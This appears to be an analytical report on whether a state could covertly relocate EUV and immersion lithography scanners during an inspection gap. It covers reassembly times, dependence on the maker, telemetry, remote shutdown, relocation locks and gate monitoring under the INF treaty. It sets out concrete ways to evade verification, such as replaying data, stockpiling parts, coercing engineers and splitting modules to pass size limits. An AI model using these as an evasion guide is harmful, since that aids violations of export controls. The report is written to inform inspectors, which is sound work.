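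Masks are easier to supply. A chip design needs a set of them, roughly one per patterned layer, and making them requires a specialised plant. But each mask is only about 15 centimetres square, so a state could have a second set made before the gap and bring it in by car.

IAPS estimates that a new fab costs $10–20 billion, 70 to 80 percent of it for equipment. A line with one EUV scanner would be smaller, processing about 4,000 wafers a month on the earlier assumptions, but it wouldn't be proportionally cheaper because it would still need at least one machine of nearly every kind.

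A state could try to avoid buying most of this by sending wafers back to the declared fab for etching and deposition. With 20 EUV layers, each wafer would make about 20 round trips, each risking contamination and delay. That might be tolerable for a hall on the same campus, but it would be very impractical over a few hundred kilometres.

### What can be ready before the gap

Almost everything described so far can be in place before the scanner leaves its old fab. Engineers can test an empty floor by walking across it and recording its movement while trains pass. They can shake the bare pedestal to measure its stiffness, certify the clean room, run the chillers against a dummy load, and tune the etching and deposition tools on wafers from the declared fab. Companies that buy scanners already work largely in this order. At Albany the clean room was close to certification when the first parts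 of the scanner arrived, and Intel prepared its Irish building first.

Once the scanner arrives, the crew has to connect and align it, print test wafers and adjust the other tools to match what it prints. The crew usually has to move the laser too, unless the state can get a spare. This work and the move itself have to fit into the gap, but construction doesn't, because it can be finished before the move. The need for a suitable building is therefore no reason to assume that a moved scanner stays idle for months. Construction makes the project more expensive and adds signatures, but these appear before the move, while inspectors still have access to the declared sites and may have no right to visit the new one.

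This assumes that the state sees the gap coming. If an accident or a sudden war cuts off the inspectors, a state with no hall would have to start building then, and an EUV hall could easily take longer to build than the gap lasts. But a state that expels the inspectors chooses the date, so it can finish the hall first. Inspectors should therefore be cautious and keep assuming that the hall is finished, unless they have good reason to think otherwise.

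### Three possible destinations

A new hidden building takes the most preparation. The Albany building is expected to cost $614 million, has about 4,600 square metres of clean room, and took more than two years to build. A covert hall could be much smaller, and a government that already has advanced fabs could afford it. The production line would cost more than the hall, and ordering its machines would involve many suppliers. All this preparation gives other people years to notice the project, although it doesn't lengthen the gap that the state needs.

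An older fab with spare clean-room space is a much easier choice for an immersion scanner. It already has the stiff floor, filtered air and many of the supporting tools, so the state might only have to prepare a pedestal and connections. But its etching and metrology equipment may be too old for advanced chips, and a plant built for 200-millimetre wafers would need an almost entirely new production line.

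An old fab often has too low a ceiling for an EUV scanner and no suitable hydrogen supply, and its sub-fab may be full. Chipmakers have raised ceilings in old buildings before, so adapting the fab would probably take a long renovation rather than a new building. Much of the work would happen indoors, at a site that normally receives chipmaking machines. A High-NA scanner would be harder to fit, and a visitor writing on EUV Litho expected fabs to need new buildings for it.

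Another declared fab of the same company may need hardly any preparation. If it already runs EUV scanners, it has the crane, the hydrogen and trained staff, and it may have an empty bay reserved for a future delivery. Even a newly built pedestal there would have an innocent explanation. But inspectors know the address and have a list of what should be inside, so they will find a scanner that stays there if they count carefully.

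The state also gains little from such a move if the gap covers both fabs, since it could print the same chips without moving anything. The move makes more sense if the second fab is outside the gap but under looser production checks, or if the state wants to fill an empty bay there after moving its scanner elsewhere. Inspectors could catch that substitution by counting the scanners in both fabs on the same day and checking the serial numbers of the main modules.

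## How long reassembly and requalification take

The second premise is that a moved scanner cannot work again for months. Ordinary deliveries are a better guide to this than the evidence usually cited, because ASML normally tests a scanner fully assembled before dismantling it for shipping, so an ordinary delivery already moves a working scanner. The usual evidence is ASML's statement that its first High-NA scanner took 250 engineers six months to install, which was an unusual job.

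### From crates to the first exposure

The crew starts with the heaviest pieces. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) divides the main body of an EUV scanner into a bottom module with the wafer stages, a middle module with the projection optics and a top module, presumably with the mask stage. The light source is separate. The crew lowers the bottom module onto the pedestal, levels it and stacks the others on top with the crane. The modules must line up closely because the fine actuators inside can only correct small errors. The crew then removes the transport clamps and reconnects the pipes, cables and beam line.

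Next, the crew closes the chambers, checks them for leaks and pumps out the air. Most of the air leaves quickly, but water clinging to the inner surfaces can take days to come off, and it would damage the mirrors under EUV light. If a seal leaks, the crew may have to let the air back in and start again.

Restarting the light source is also delicate. In the scanner that Intel moved to Ireland, a 25-kilowatt laser fires 50,000 times a second and hits each droplet of tin twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The crew has to aim and time the beam, which starts on the floor below, to hit fast-moving droplets about 0.03 millimetres wide.

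Once there is light, the crew can measure errors in the optics and adjust the mirrors to reduce them. Recent EUV models have a sensor in the wafer stage to measure these errors. The crew also has to calibrate the stages. *Photolithography Control System* (2024) explains that the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during an exposure and have to stay synchronised. In a standard EUV scanner the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer, because the optics shrink the pattern by the same factor. The crew prints grids of marks, measures where they land and corrects the stages. The calibration data saved at the old site provides a starting point, but the journey and the new floor change enough that the crew has to measure everything again.

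Unlike an EUV scanner, an immersion scanner has no vacuum chamber or tin source. Its crew has to restore a bubble-free film of water and realign a much smaller laser, then calibrate the optics and stages in a similar way.

The first exposure, when the scanner prints a pattern in resist, shows that all the main parts work together, but not that the scanner can print the same pattern accurately on thousands of wafers.

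### What the acceptance tests measure

In an acceptance test, the customer checks that a new machine meets the contract's requirements for performance, accuracy and speed under fab-like conditions, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*. Four properties matter most for print quality:

- **Overlay** is how well one layer lines up with another. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) points out that the error varies across a wafer, so measuring it in a few places can miss a bad region.
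- **Focus** is whether the sharpest part of the image falls within the resist. The usable range is proportional to λ / NA², so a High-NA scanner has only about 36 percent of the range of a standard EUV scanner.
- **Dose** is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. An error in dose makes lines too wide or too narrow.
- **Linewidth uniformity** is how little the width of identical lines varies across the wafer.

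Maas and colleagues list a linewidth variation of at most 0.7 nanometres for the NXE:3800E, a recent standard EUV model. Overlay must be within 0.8 nanometres when the same wafer stage prints both layers, and within 0.9 nanometres when engineers compare the scanner with reference wafers. The scanner must also expose at least 220 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

The comparison with reference wafers shows whether a scanner matches other machines. ASML's scanners match so well that chipmakers can print successive layers on different ones. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) reports that competitors' machines are far behind in matching. A state with a single EUV scanner in a hidden hall could avoid most of the matching by printing every EUV layer on it, but would still have to match the scanner to the DUV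 machines that print the coarser layers.

### Documented installation times

The six-month figure comes from an ASML spokesperson on a February 2024 press tour, quoted in the Taipei Times. ASML had shipped the first High-NA scanner to Intel in Oregon only in late December 2023, so the figure must have been a forecast, at least for that site. Intel finished assembling the machine in April, after about four months, and then began calibrating it. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* dates the first wafer exposure to the third quarter of 2024, six to nine months after shipment.

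This was also the first time anyone had fully assembled and tested that scanner. ASML had skipped the factory stage, so the engineers in Oregon worked out some of the procedures as they went. They installed a second High-NA scanner faster, according to TrendForce's *Intel Completes Assembly of Second High-NA EUV System, ASML Confirms* (2024). A crew rebuilding a scanner that had been running the month before would avoid many of the first machine's problems.

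Later High-NA installations still took a long time. ASML shipped its first EXE:5200B, the production version, in the second quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025). The customer was "almost certainly" Intel (van Gerven, 2025), and Intel had completed acceptance testing of an EXE:5200B by mid-December. If this was the same machine, shipment to acceptance took between five and a half and eight and a half months. The Belgian research centre imec announced in March 2026 that its own EXE:5200 had arrived, and expected to finish qualifying it in the fourth quarter (Silicon Saxony, 2026).

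Rapidus's installation is the best-dated case for a standard EUV scanner. *Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) says the company brought the scanner into its plant on 25 December 2024. The first exposure followed on 1 April, 14 weeks later and about 15 weeks after the first parts had reached Japan. *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that Koike, Rapidus's chief executive, said nobody in the world had managed an exposure so soon after delivery. He has reason to boast, but if his claim is true, 14 weeks was a record rather than a typical time.

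News reports can make installation look much faster than it is. Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus expected to finish installing its scanner by the end of December, three months before the scanner exposed a wafer. Presumably this meant the modules would be in place. An inspector who learns that a scanner has been "installed" somewhere shouldn't assume that it can print.

Intel's transfer of a scanner from Oregon to Ireland is the closest thing to a documented EUV relocation. The scanner arrived by March 2022 and produced first light later that year, probably in the second half, so reaching first light took about three to nine months. Some of that time went to getting a new building's systems working. The arrival date is also imprecise, and first light comes before first exposure.

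Nobody seems to have published the full time a relocation takes, from the last wafer at the old site to the first production wafer at the new one. Such moves are routine enough that ASML hires people for them. Its job advertisement for an *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer* describes relocating EUV equipment "from unloading to final system testing", and its advertisement for a similar post in Arizona mentions inspection, alignment and functional tests. Neither gives a duration. Published times for immersion scanners are just as hard to find, so any estimate for them has to start from their simpler construction compared with EUV scanners.

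In June 2026, engineers from ASML's Korean branch went to Samsung's new fab in Texas, expecting to stay for six to eight weeks (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Texas fab gains momentum with the arrival of ASML engineers*). That could be how long a major stage of installation takes, but the engineers may have been working on several scanners or only part of one.

The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reported that ASML wanted to cut the time from starting production to shipping from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. The saving doesn't apply directly to a customer's site, but the factory starts with less complete parts than a relocation crew would have, so a well-equipped crew might rebuild a scanner in less than 15 weeks. ASML intends to save some of the time by testing less. Its finance chief said that customers were open to this, and a government in a hurry would probably be even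 more willing.

### From a working scanner to a working process

After the scanner meets its specification, the fab still has to show that the whole process makes good chips. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of steps in chip manufacturing at 500 to 1,200. It explains that two machines with the same settings can still perform differently, because parts age and the mix of products changes. A new etching machine may therefore need different settings from the one in the declared fab, even if it is the same model.

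Engineers do much of this work in short loops, in which they print one layer, etch it, measure the result and adjust. A loop can take only a few days, but some faults appear only when a wafer has gone through the complete process. Koike says the complete process normally takes 120 days in a conventional fab, or 50 days for urgent wafers. Rapidus hopes to reduce these times to 50 and 15 days by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches.

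Rapidus started its first lot of wafers on 16 June 2025, 11 weeks after the first exposure. Processing the lot took almost 13 days, and on 10 July the company had measurements from working transistors. But Koike did not disclose how many functional chips Rapidus had made, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025), and the company did not plan mass production until 2027.

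A state relocating a scanner has a much easier task than Rapidus, which was developing a new process in its first fab. The state would already have a working design, settings for every step and a set of masks. The masks could save a lot of time. Chipmakers distort the shapes on a mask to compensate for how a particular scanner, resist and etch reproduce them, and Patel and Koch say that preparing such masks traditionally takes many months after acceptance. A state that moves the same scanner and keeps the same process can use copies of its existing masks.

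In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had qualified High-NA EUV scanners, in addition to standard EUV scanners, for certain layers of its existing 18A process. Intel was shipping processors made this way, with yields that matched those from the standard scanners. The announcement came about seven months after Intel accepted the EXE:5200B scanner and more than two years after it assembled its first High-NA machine. Intel had to introduce a new type of optics without risking a commercial product, so a covert fab using a familiar scanner could move faster.

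### What a state in a hurry could skip

A state moving its own scanner must still reach the first exposure, but it could skip formal acceptance, which protects a buyer who has paid for a certain performance. It could leave out long reliability runs and accept a lower speed, as long as overlay, focus and dose were good enough to make working chips.

Fabs already use scanners that fall short in some respects. In *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, van Gerven (2026) reported that High-NA machines were available 84 percent of the time in July 2026, while ASML's year-end target was 90 percent. The same article gives the EXE:5200B's speed in acceptance testing as 135 wafers an hour, compared with 175 in December. Different doses may explain the gap, because a higher dose takes longer to deliver.

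Early EUV scanners were much further from their targets. When ASML first shipped the NXE:3400B, a model for volume production, its light source reached only half the intended power. If a relocated scanner ran at half speed, it would expose about 2,000 wafers a month instead of the 4,100 assumed earlier. Waiting a month to double the speed would increase total output only if the state expected to have more than two months left to use the scanner.

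Overlay is harder to compromise on, but the state could choose a less demanding chip. The NXE:3400C, an older production model, had a matched-overlay limit of 1.5 nanometres, compared with 0.9 for the NXE:3800E. A crew could stop adjusting a newer scanner at 1.5 nanometres and print a design from the older model's generation. If it printed a more demanding design anyway, the dies in the worst-aligned regions would fail. If only the outer 15 millimetres of a 300-millimetre wafer were bad, the state would lose about 19 percent of the area. That would be a serious loss for a company, but probably acceptable to a government that wants the chips badly enough.

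Random defects could cost far more. A simple model gives the share of good dies as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of the dies work, and at 0.3 only 9 percent do. With 4,100 wafers a month and 60 dies per wafer, that is about 110,000 good dies a month in the first case and 22,000 in the second. The real loss would be smaller, because designers can often switch off a damaged part of a chip and use the rest.

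Full process qualification is therefore the easiest step for a state to skip. A commercial fab wouldn't start selling chips at a yield of 9 percent, but a state could start production at that yield and improve the process as it went. It could also find many of the defects before the scanner arrives, while tuning the other machines in the new hall.

The second premise is mostly right for EUV scanners. With a finished hall, a rehearsed crew and no major damage, about 15 weeks from shutdown to the first production wafer seems possible, though the crew would have to reach first exposure several weeks faster than Rapidus did. The premise is much weaker for immersion scanners, which might be back in production after five weeks.

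The table's estimates are in weeks and assume that the crew has the necessary expertise, software and spare parts. Requalification ends when the state is willing to start production, not when the first chips are finished. The totals add the stages end to end, although some of the work can overlap. The rows marked "documented" are from new installations, since no relocation has comparable dates.

| Stage | Immersion DUV | EUV | High-NA EUV |
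|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (inferred) | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Transport within a country (inferred) | up to 1 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Reassembly to first exposure (inferred) | 2–6 | 8–26 | 12–40 |
| Delivery to first exposure (documented) | no figure | 14–15, Rapidus | 27–40 from shipment, Intel's first |
| Requalification to start of production (inferred) | 2–8 | 4–26 | 6–30 |
| First exposure to first lot (documented) | no figure | 11, Rapidus | no figure |
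| Total for a relocation (inferred) | 5–17 | 15–61 | 22–80 |

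## Whether a scanner can be moved without its maker

Those estimates assume a crew with the right expertise, software and spare parts. Gerstl reports in *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* that ASML says customers cannot take an EUV scanner apart, move it and restart it elsewhere by themselves. There is no public record of anyone trying, so the third premise has to be judged by what such a move would require.

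A crew working without ASML might lack tooling, written procedures, trained engineers, software access, spare parts or the usual data connection to the company. Some of these gaps could block the move, others would only slow it down, and a few would only alert ASML.

### Tooling and procedures

ASML sells a relocation service that covers planning, engineers, materials and rented tooling, and it can refurbish or upgrade the scanner at the same time. Because ASML rents out the tooling, few customers seem likely to own a full set, and a request to rent one would alert ASML to the move.

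A state could copy some of the tools needed to move a scanner. Lifting frames and transport clamps are precision metalwork, and a good machine shop could reproduce them from a set that ASML had brought in for a legitimate installation. Alignment tools would be harder to copy. If the state starts a year or so ahead, a lack of tools would probably delay the move but not prevent it.

ASML also shares some written material through its customer portal, CustomerNet, which holds technical documents, training courses and software tools. ASML doesn't say whether customers can download the relocation procedures for EUV scanners. The fab's engineers will have watched ASML install the machine, and they can take notes. A crew that reconstructs the procedure from those notes will make more mistakes than one with the official procedure, and a mistake on an EUV scanner can ruin a mirror.

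For older scanners these obstacles are low, because people routinely trade and move the machines. Infineon leaves removal to the buyer, who may or may not hire ASML. ASML removed the used 193-nanometre dry scanner listed in Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN AT:1100*, but Moov offers to arrange its shipping and refurbishment. ASML itself resells used scanners, including early models from its NXT line, which consists mostly of immersion machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. EUV scanners have no comparable open market.

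### Engineers

ASML's engineers are harder to replace than its tools. ASML advertises for EUV relocation engineers who work independently on well-defined tasks, follow an installation plan, collect diagnostic data and consult remote experts. The job is 75 percent travel, so they probably see many installations, while a fab's own staff see only a few. A covert crew could learn the well-defined tasks, but it would find it harder to do without the remote experts, who have probably seen the same faults at other fabs.

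A fab that has run EUV scanners for years has some of this expertise. ASML trains customers' engineers in the Netherlands and Taiwan to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Bloomberg report, says certain customers do some of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. But routine maintenance is much easier than realigning a whole scanner after a move.

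A state could also hire former ASML employees. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where they work. Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by early 2025. Some worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. China's recruitment drive for semiconductor experts offered signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). More than 100 ASML staff supported the assembly of Intel's scanner in Ireland. Bonuses of $700,000 each for 100 people would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV scanner.

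Much of this account comes from two anonymous people. If they are right, a state can assemble a team of the maker's veterans and hide their work for years. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips, largely because the researchers struggled to obtain good enough optics. A relocation crew would be better placed because the optics come with the scanner.

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that physical access to the machine cannot give a state the accumulated experience, supplier relationships and maintenance capabilities needed to reproduce and operate the technology at competitive performance and scale. This is convincing for a country that has never run an EUV scanner, but less so for a state with a declared EUV fab, whose engineers use the machines every day and whose government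 may accept worse performance than any company would.

For immersion scanners, there is more direct evidence that others can do ASML's work. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate upgrades on DUV machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. According to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says other technicians could take over servicing the company's machines in China, where it has about 343 immersion scanners.

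Fouquet has an interest in saying so. He was responding to the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would restrict sales and servicing of these scanners in China. The bill counts remote support, calibration, training and software updates as servicing, along with repairs. Bank of America estimates that a full ban could cost ASML 14–15 percent of its revenue. ASML therefore argues that customers can run immersion scanners without its help, but not EUV scanners. Both claims suit the company, but they could be true because the machines differ so much.

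*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) predicts that a service ban would have more effect. It says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. But even if only ASML can do that work, a state could have a scanner serviced just before the gap, move it in five weeks and print chips for several months before the next service is due.

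A government may find it easier to get help from ASML's current employees in the country than from its former ones. It can pay them, order them to cooperate or threaten their families. Headquarters could refuse to take part and cancel their passwords, but the engineers would still know how to do the work. The government can also put pressure on the company itself. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that China recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls.

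Something similar has happened with machine tools in Russia. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, several companies sold machines made by DMG Mori, a large manufacturer, to the Russian arms industry, and a former sales director of DMG Mori's Russian subsidiary founded one of those companies, according to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools*. In June 2022 a firm named Service Pro signed a 962 million rouble contract to supply and commission equipment for a company that serves state arms plants.

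### Software and spare parts

The AT:1100 in Moov's listing has neither a hard disk nor a laser, so a buyer would have to find both before the scanner could print anything. A state that moves its own scanner keeps the disk, along with the software and calibration data on it. However, ASML has not disclosed whether the functions for realigning an EUV scanner need passwords or licences that only it can issue. If they do, the crew could not realign the scanner until they found a cooperative insider or a way around the protection.

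Software restrictions have not stopped Chinese engineers from adapting immersion scanners. In December 2024 the United States restricted licences for software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multiple exposures, but Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools to do this. EUV software is probably a harder target, since far fewer people have worked on it.

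The need for spare parts limits how long a relocated scanner can run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that EUV scanners quickly stop working without ASML's parts. Tin contaminates the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma, and Silicon Canals reports that it needs replacing about once a year. If a crew fitted a new collector just before the move, and it wore only while the scanner was running, it might last for most of a year's production. That would be close to 49,000 wafers on the earlier assumptions, so the need to replace the collector does little to prevent a violation that lasts a few months.

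Other parts fail less predictably, and moving the scanner makes failures more likely. A state could stockpile parts beforehand by ordering slightly more than it needs. ASML also keeps spare parts close to its customers so that it can meet more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. The government could easily seize a depot inside the country, though ASML would certainly notice. The state could also take parts from another EUV scanner, though it would lose that scanner's output. Doing so may be the only quick way to replace a broken mirror, since Reuters cites Zeiss as saying that the mirrors take months to produce.

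### What a lost connection proves

EUV scanners communicate continuously with ASML, which can detect interruptions and abnormal activity, according to a company presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. But ASML could not remotely distinguish a move from a power cut, a network fault or a deliberate disconnection.

Losing contact with a scanner is weak evidence by itself that it has been moved, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a scanner loses contact for more than a day twice a year for innocent reasons, and its owner has a one in a thousand chance of relocating it in any year. Only about one such outage in 2,000 would then come from a relocation. Long outages are more suspicious. If innocent outages of 11 weeks or more happen once per hundred scanner-years, about one in eleven outages that long would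 come from a relocation. ASML would then have good reason to send someone to look, but an inspectorate couldn't declare a violation on that basis.

The signal could become useless during an inspection gap. A government that expels inspectors can disconnect every scanner in the country on the same day and call it a security measure. A lost connection would then no longer distinguish the scanners that were moved from those still in place.

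A working connection is more informative than a lost one. The earlier estimates put the time from shutdown to first exposure at a new site at 11 weeks or more for an EUV scanner and about three weeks for an immersion scanner. If an EUV scanner stops sending data for four days and then sends genuine exposure data again, nobody has relocated it in between. A record with no long outages would be good evidence that the scanner stayed where it was.

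But the data would have to be authentic. A state could replay old recordings, or connect a different scanner and give it the missing one's identity. It could also route data from the new site through the declared fab's network, which would hide the new location but not the weeks without data during the move. Cryptographic signatures made by hardware deep inside the scanner would make it harder to replay data or substitute a scanner. Inspectors would also need a right to see the data, because it currently goes to ASML.

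### Remote shutdown

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely shut off an EUV scanner. According to the version in Taipei Times, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability when they asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The sources were anonymous and ASML declined to comment. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, had already said publicly that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable.

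Nobody has disclosed how the remote shutdown works. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* says ASML is believed to have added it during regular servicing and updates. If ASML has to send a command over the data connection, a crew can prevent the shutdown by disconnecting the scanner first. If the scanner instead needs a fresh authorisation from ASML every few weeks, a disconnected scanner would eventually stop working. The second design could block a relocation, but there is no public evidence that ASML uses it.

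The Taiwan scenario is also easier for ASML than a covert relocation, because the invasion would be obvious and the fab's owner would want the scanners disabled. In a covert relocation, the owner would be helping the state or obeying it, and ASML would have to disable a customer's expensive machine because it had stopped sending data.

The table gives a judgement on each dependency for a state that has prepared in advance.

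| What the crew lacks | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Rented tooling | slows slightly | slows; a rental request alerts ASML |
| Written procedures | slows slightly | slows and raises the risk of damage |
| ASML's engineers | slows | slows a lot; could block a first attempt |
| Software access | slows | unknown; could block |
| Spare parts | slows | limits running time; a broken mirror could block |
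| Data connection | alerts ASML, if the scanner has one | alerts ASML |

The third premise is therefore false for immersion scanners and unproven for EUV scanners. Without ASML's help, the 15-week minimum for an EUV relocation looks very optimistic. Six months to a year seems more likely, with a real chance that the scanner never works properly again. A state with former ASML installation engineers and a second scanner to take parts from would do better.

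### Relocation locks on machine tools

Some makers of computer-controlled machine tools have built in a stronger dependency on the maker than any ASML has made public. These tools cut metal parts precisely, including parts for weapons, and their makers want to stop buyers from reselling them to prohibited users. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* says the Japanese company Citizen began fitting motion detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard in April 2007. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007) reported that Citizen's competitor Yamazaki Mazak had started installing them on all new machines by December of that year.

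When the detector registers a move, the machine stops working until the operator enters a code that only the maker can issue. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* explains that each code is unique, so an old one won't restart the machine after another move. The maker can check where the machine has gone before releasing the code. The patent *Numerical Control Device* describes a different method, in which the controller looks up the region of its internet address and locks the machine if the region doesn't match the registered location. This method is probably easier to defeat, because a user can route the connection through a computer in the right region.

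It is hard to say how well the locks have worked. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80 percent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, which leaves some 280 that came later. Those 280 are weak evidence that the locks failed, because many of them may never have had one. DMG Mori made its relocation sensor standard worldwide only in January 2024, and Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia's Defense Industry* reports the company as saying that it cannot track older machines without the sensor. A machine delivered directly to a weapons plant on false papers wouldn't trigger a lock either, and DMG Mori (2024) said it could not rule out illegal deliveries by third parties.

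A lock of this kind might work better on a scanner than on a lathe. The lock on a lathe may be bypassed by replacing the controller with another company's, but no other company makes a controller for an EUV scanner. Unplugging the data connection wouldn't defeat the lock, since the detector is inside the machine. But earthquakes and maintenance could set off the detector, and a false alarm would stop a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Mazak's president expected some customers to be reluctant even with ordinary machine tools. The state could also press a local employee to obtain the unlock code, so the maker would have to issue codes from abroad and report every request to inspectors.

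### When the maker helps

All of this assumes that the maker would refuse to take part. In the 1980s, two suppliers instead cooperated with the Soviet Union. The Toshiba Machine Company of Japan sold it four milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, which make less noise when their surfaces are smoother. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers and software to control the machines. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, which makes it heavier than an EUV scanner.

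Western export rules banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes of movement to the Soviet bloc, and these had nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its equipment was for that model. A second sale followed, of four smaller, five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that officials at Toshiba Machine later admitted falsifying the documents.

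The Soviet buyers did depend on their suppliers. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kongsberg employees converted the first machines back to their full, illegal specification after the machines arrived in Leningrad, and the deal included a five-year service agreement. But this dependence didn't stop the sales, because the suppliers wanted the business. The two Toshiba Machine contracts were worth about $28 million. ASML has far more to lose from such a scheme, and nothing suggests that it has attempted one. Still, a few employees were enough to carry out the Toshiba sales, if the company's claim that most of its staff knew nothing about them is true.

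A covert move within one country would also require fewer lies, since there would be no export papers to falsify. If the maker helped, it might supply a few engineers, a set of tools and a plausible explanation for the lost connection.

King's College London gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered, neither of which involves the size of the machines. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that brokered the sale, tried to blackmail the others involved and then reported them to the body that coordinated Western export controls. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and connected this with other evidence. MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal* supports the first account, saying that the US government learned of the sale from the Wako employee at the end of 1986. Other insiders may have tried to report it earlier,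 since Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* says that an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba found stifled whistle-blowers and burned records. Two of the large machines had been in place in Leningrad since December 1983, three years before the informant's report reached Washington.

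## Who would notice a scanner leaving

The fourth premise is that someone would see the move and report it. To help inspectors, someone would have to record a trace of the move, recognise it as a scanner leaving, and tell them. Most possible observers would record a trace but not recognise it. For example, a traffic camera near the fab records every passing truck, but nobody watching the footage could tell which ones carried scanner parts.

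### Inspectors at the gate

The best precedent for catching large equipment as it leaves a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Urals, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plant.

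The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allowed one main gate and at most two other exits, fitted with sensors. Aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. The host country had to declare in advance any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that came out. They had to let a vehicle go if it was too small or too light to carry a banned stage. Otherwise, the host country had to show that no crate or covered object inside was one.

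Votkinsk was a difficult site because it still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose canister was similar in size and weight to that of the banned SS-20. The SS-25 differed from the SS-20 in having a third stage and a second stage that was 20 centimetres longer, so the treaty let inspectors X-ray the canisters and open eight a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the X-ray machine still needed a lot of work in June 1989, a year after the first team arrived. In March 1990 a missile left the plant while the two sides were arguing over whether the machine was ready. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point for the treaty. But the Americans at the gate knew the missile had left, so their government could at least protest.

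START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, used simpler methods. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US agency that supplied the monitors, says the monitors had no X-ray machine. They measured the canisters, looked inside them, and recorded each missile's unique identifier. The equipment list in the US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* includes tape measures, measuring rods, floodlights and weight sensors. These methods might suit chipmakers better than X-rays, which could reveal trade secrets.

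### Applying the size rule to a scanner

The INF limit was based on a single stage, just as a limit for scanners would have to be based on a single module. At Magna, the limits were 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. The biggest air container that VRR built for ASML is about twice that length and three times that width. VRR's *RZX Container* describes a smaller container for lithography machines, with a footprint of about 3.2 by 5 metres. A gate with Magna's limits would stop both. It might let most of a scanner's other truckloads through, but inspectors need to find only one module that the scanner can't run without.

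The rule is easier to evade with a scanner than with a missile, because a scanner module consists of smaller parts, whereas a solid-fuel rocket stage can't be cut in half and rejoined. The heaviest piece in Intel's move from Oregon to Ireland weighed 15 tonnes. If inspectors set the limit at 15 tonnes, a crew could remove a few hundred kilograms from that piece and drive it out. Dividing a module further would mean more alignment work and a higher risk of contamination, perhaps adding weeks to the move. Inspectors should therefore set the limit well below the weight of the largest module, preferably based on a part that the crew would be afraid to open, such as the projection optics. They also need to measure the object itself rather than its container, since a state could build a tighter box than VRR's.

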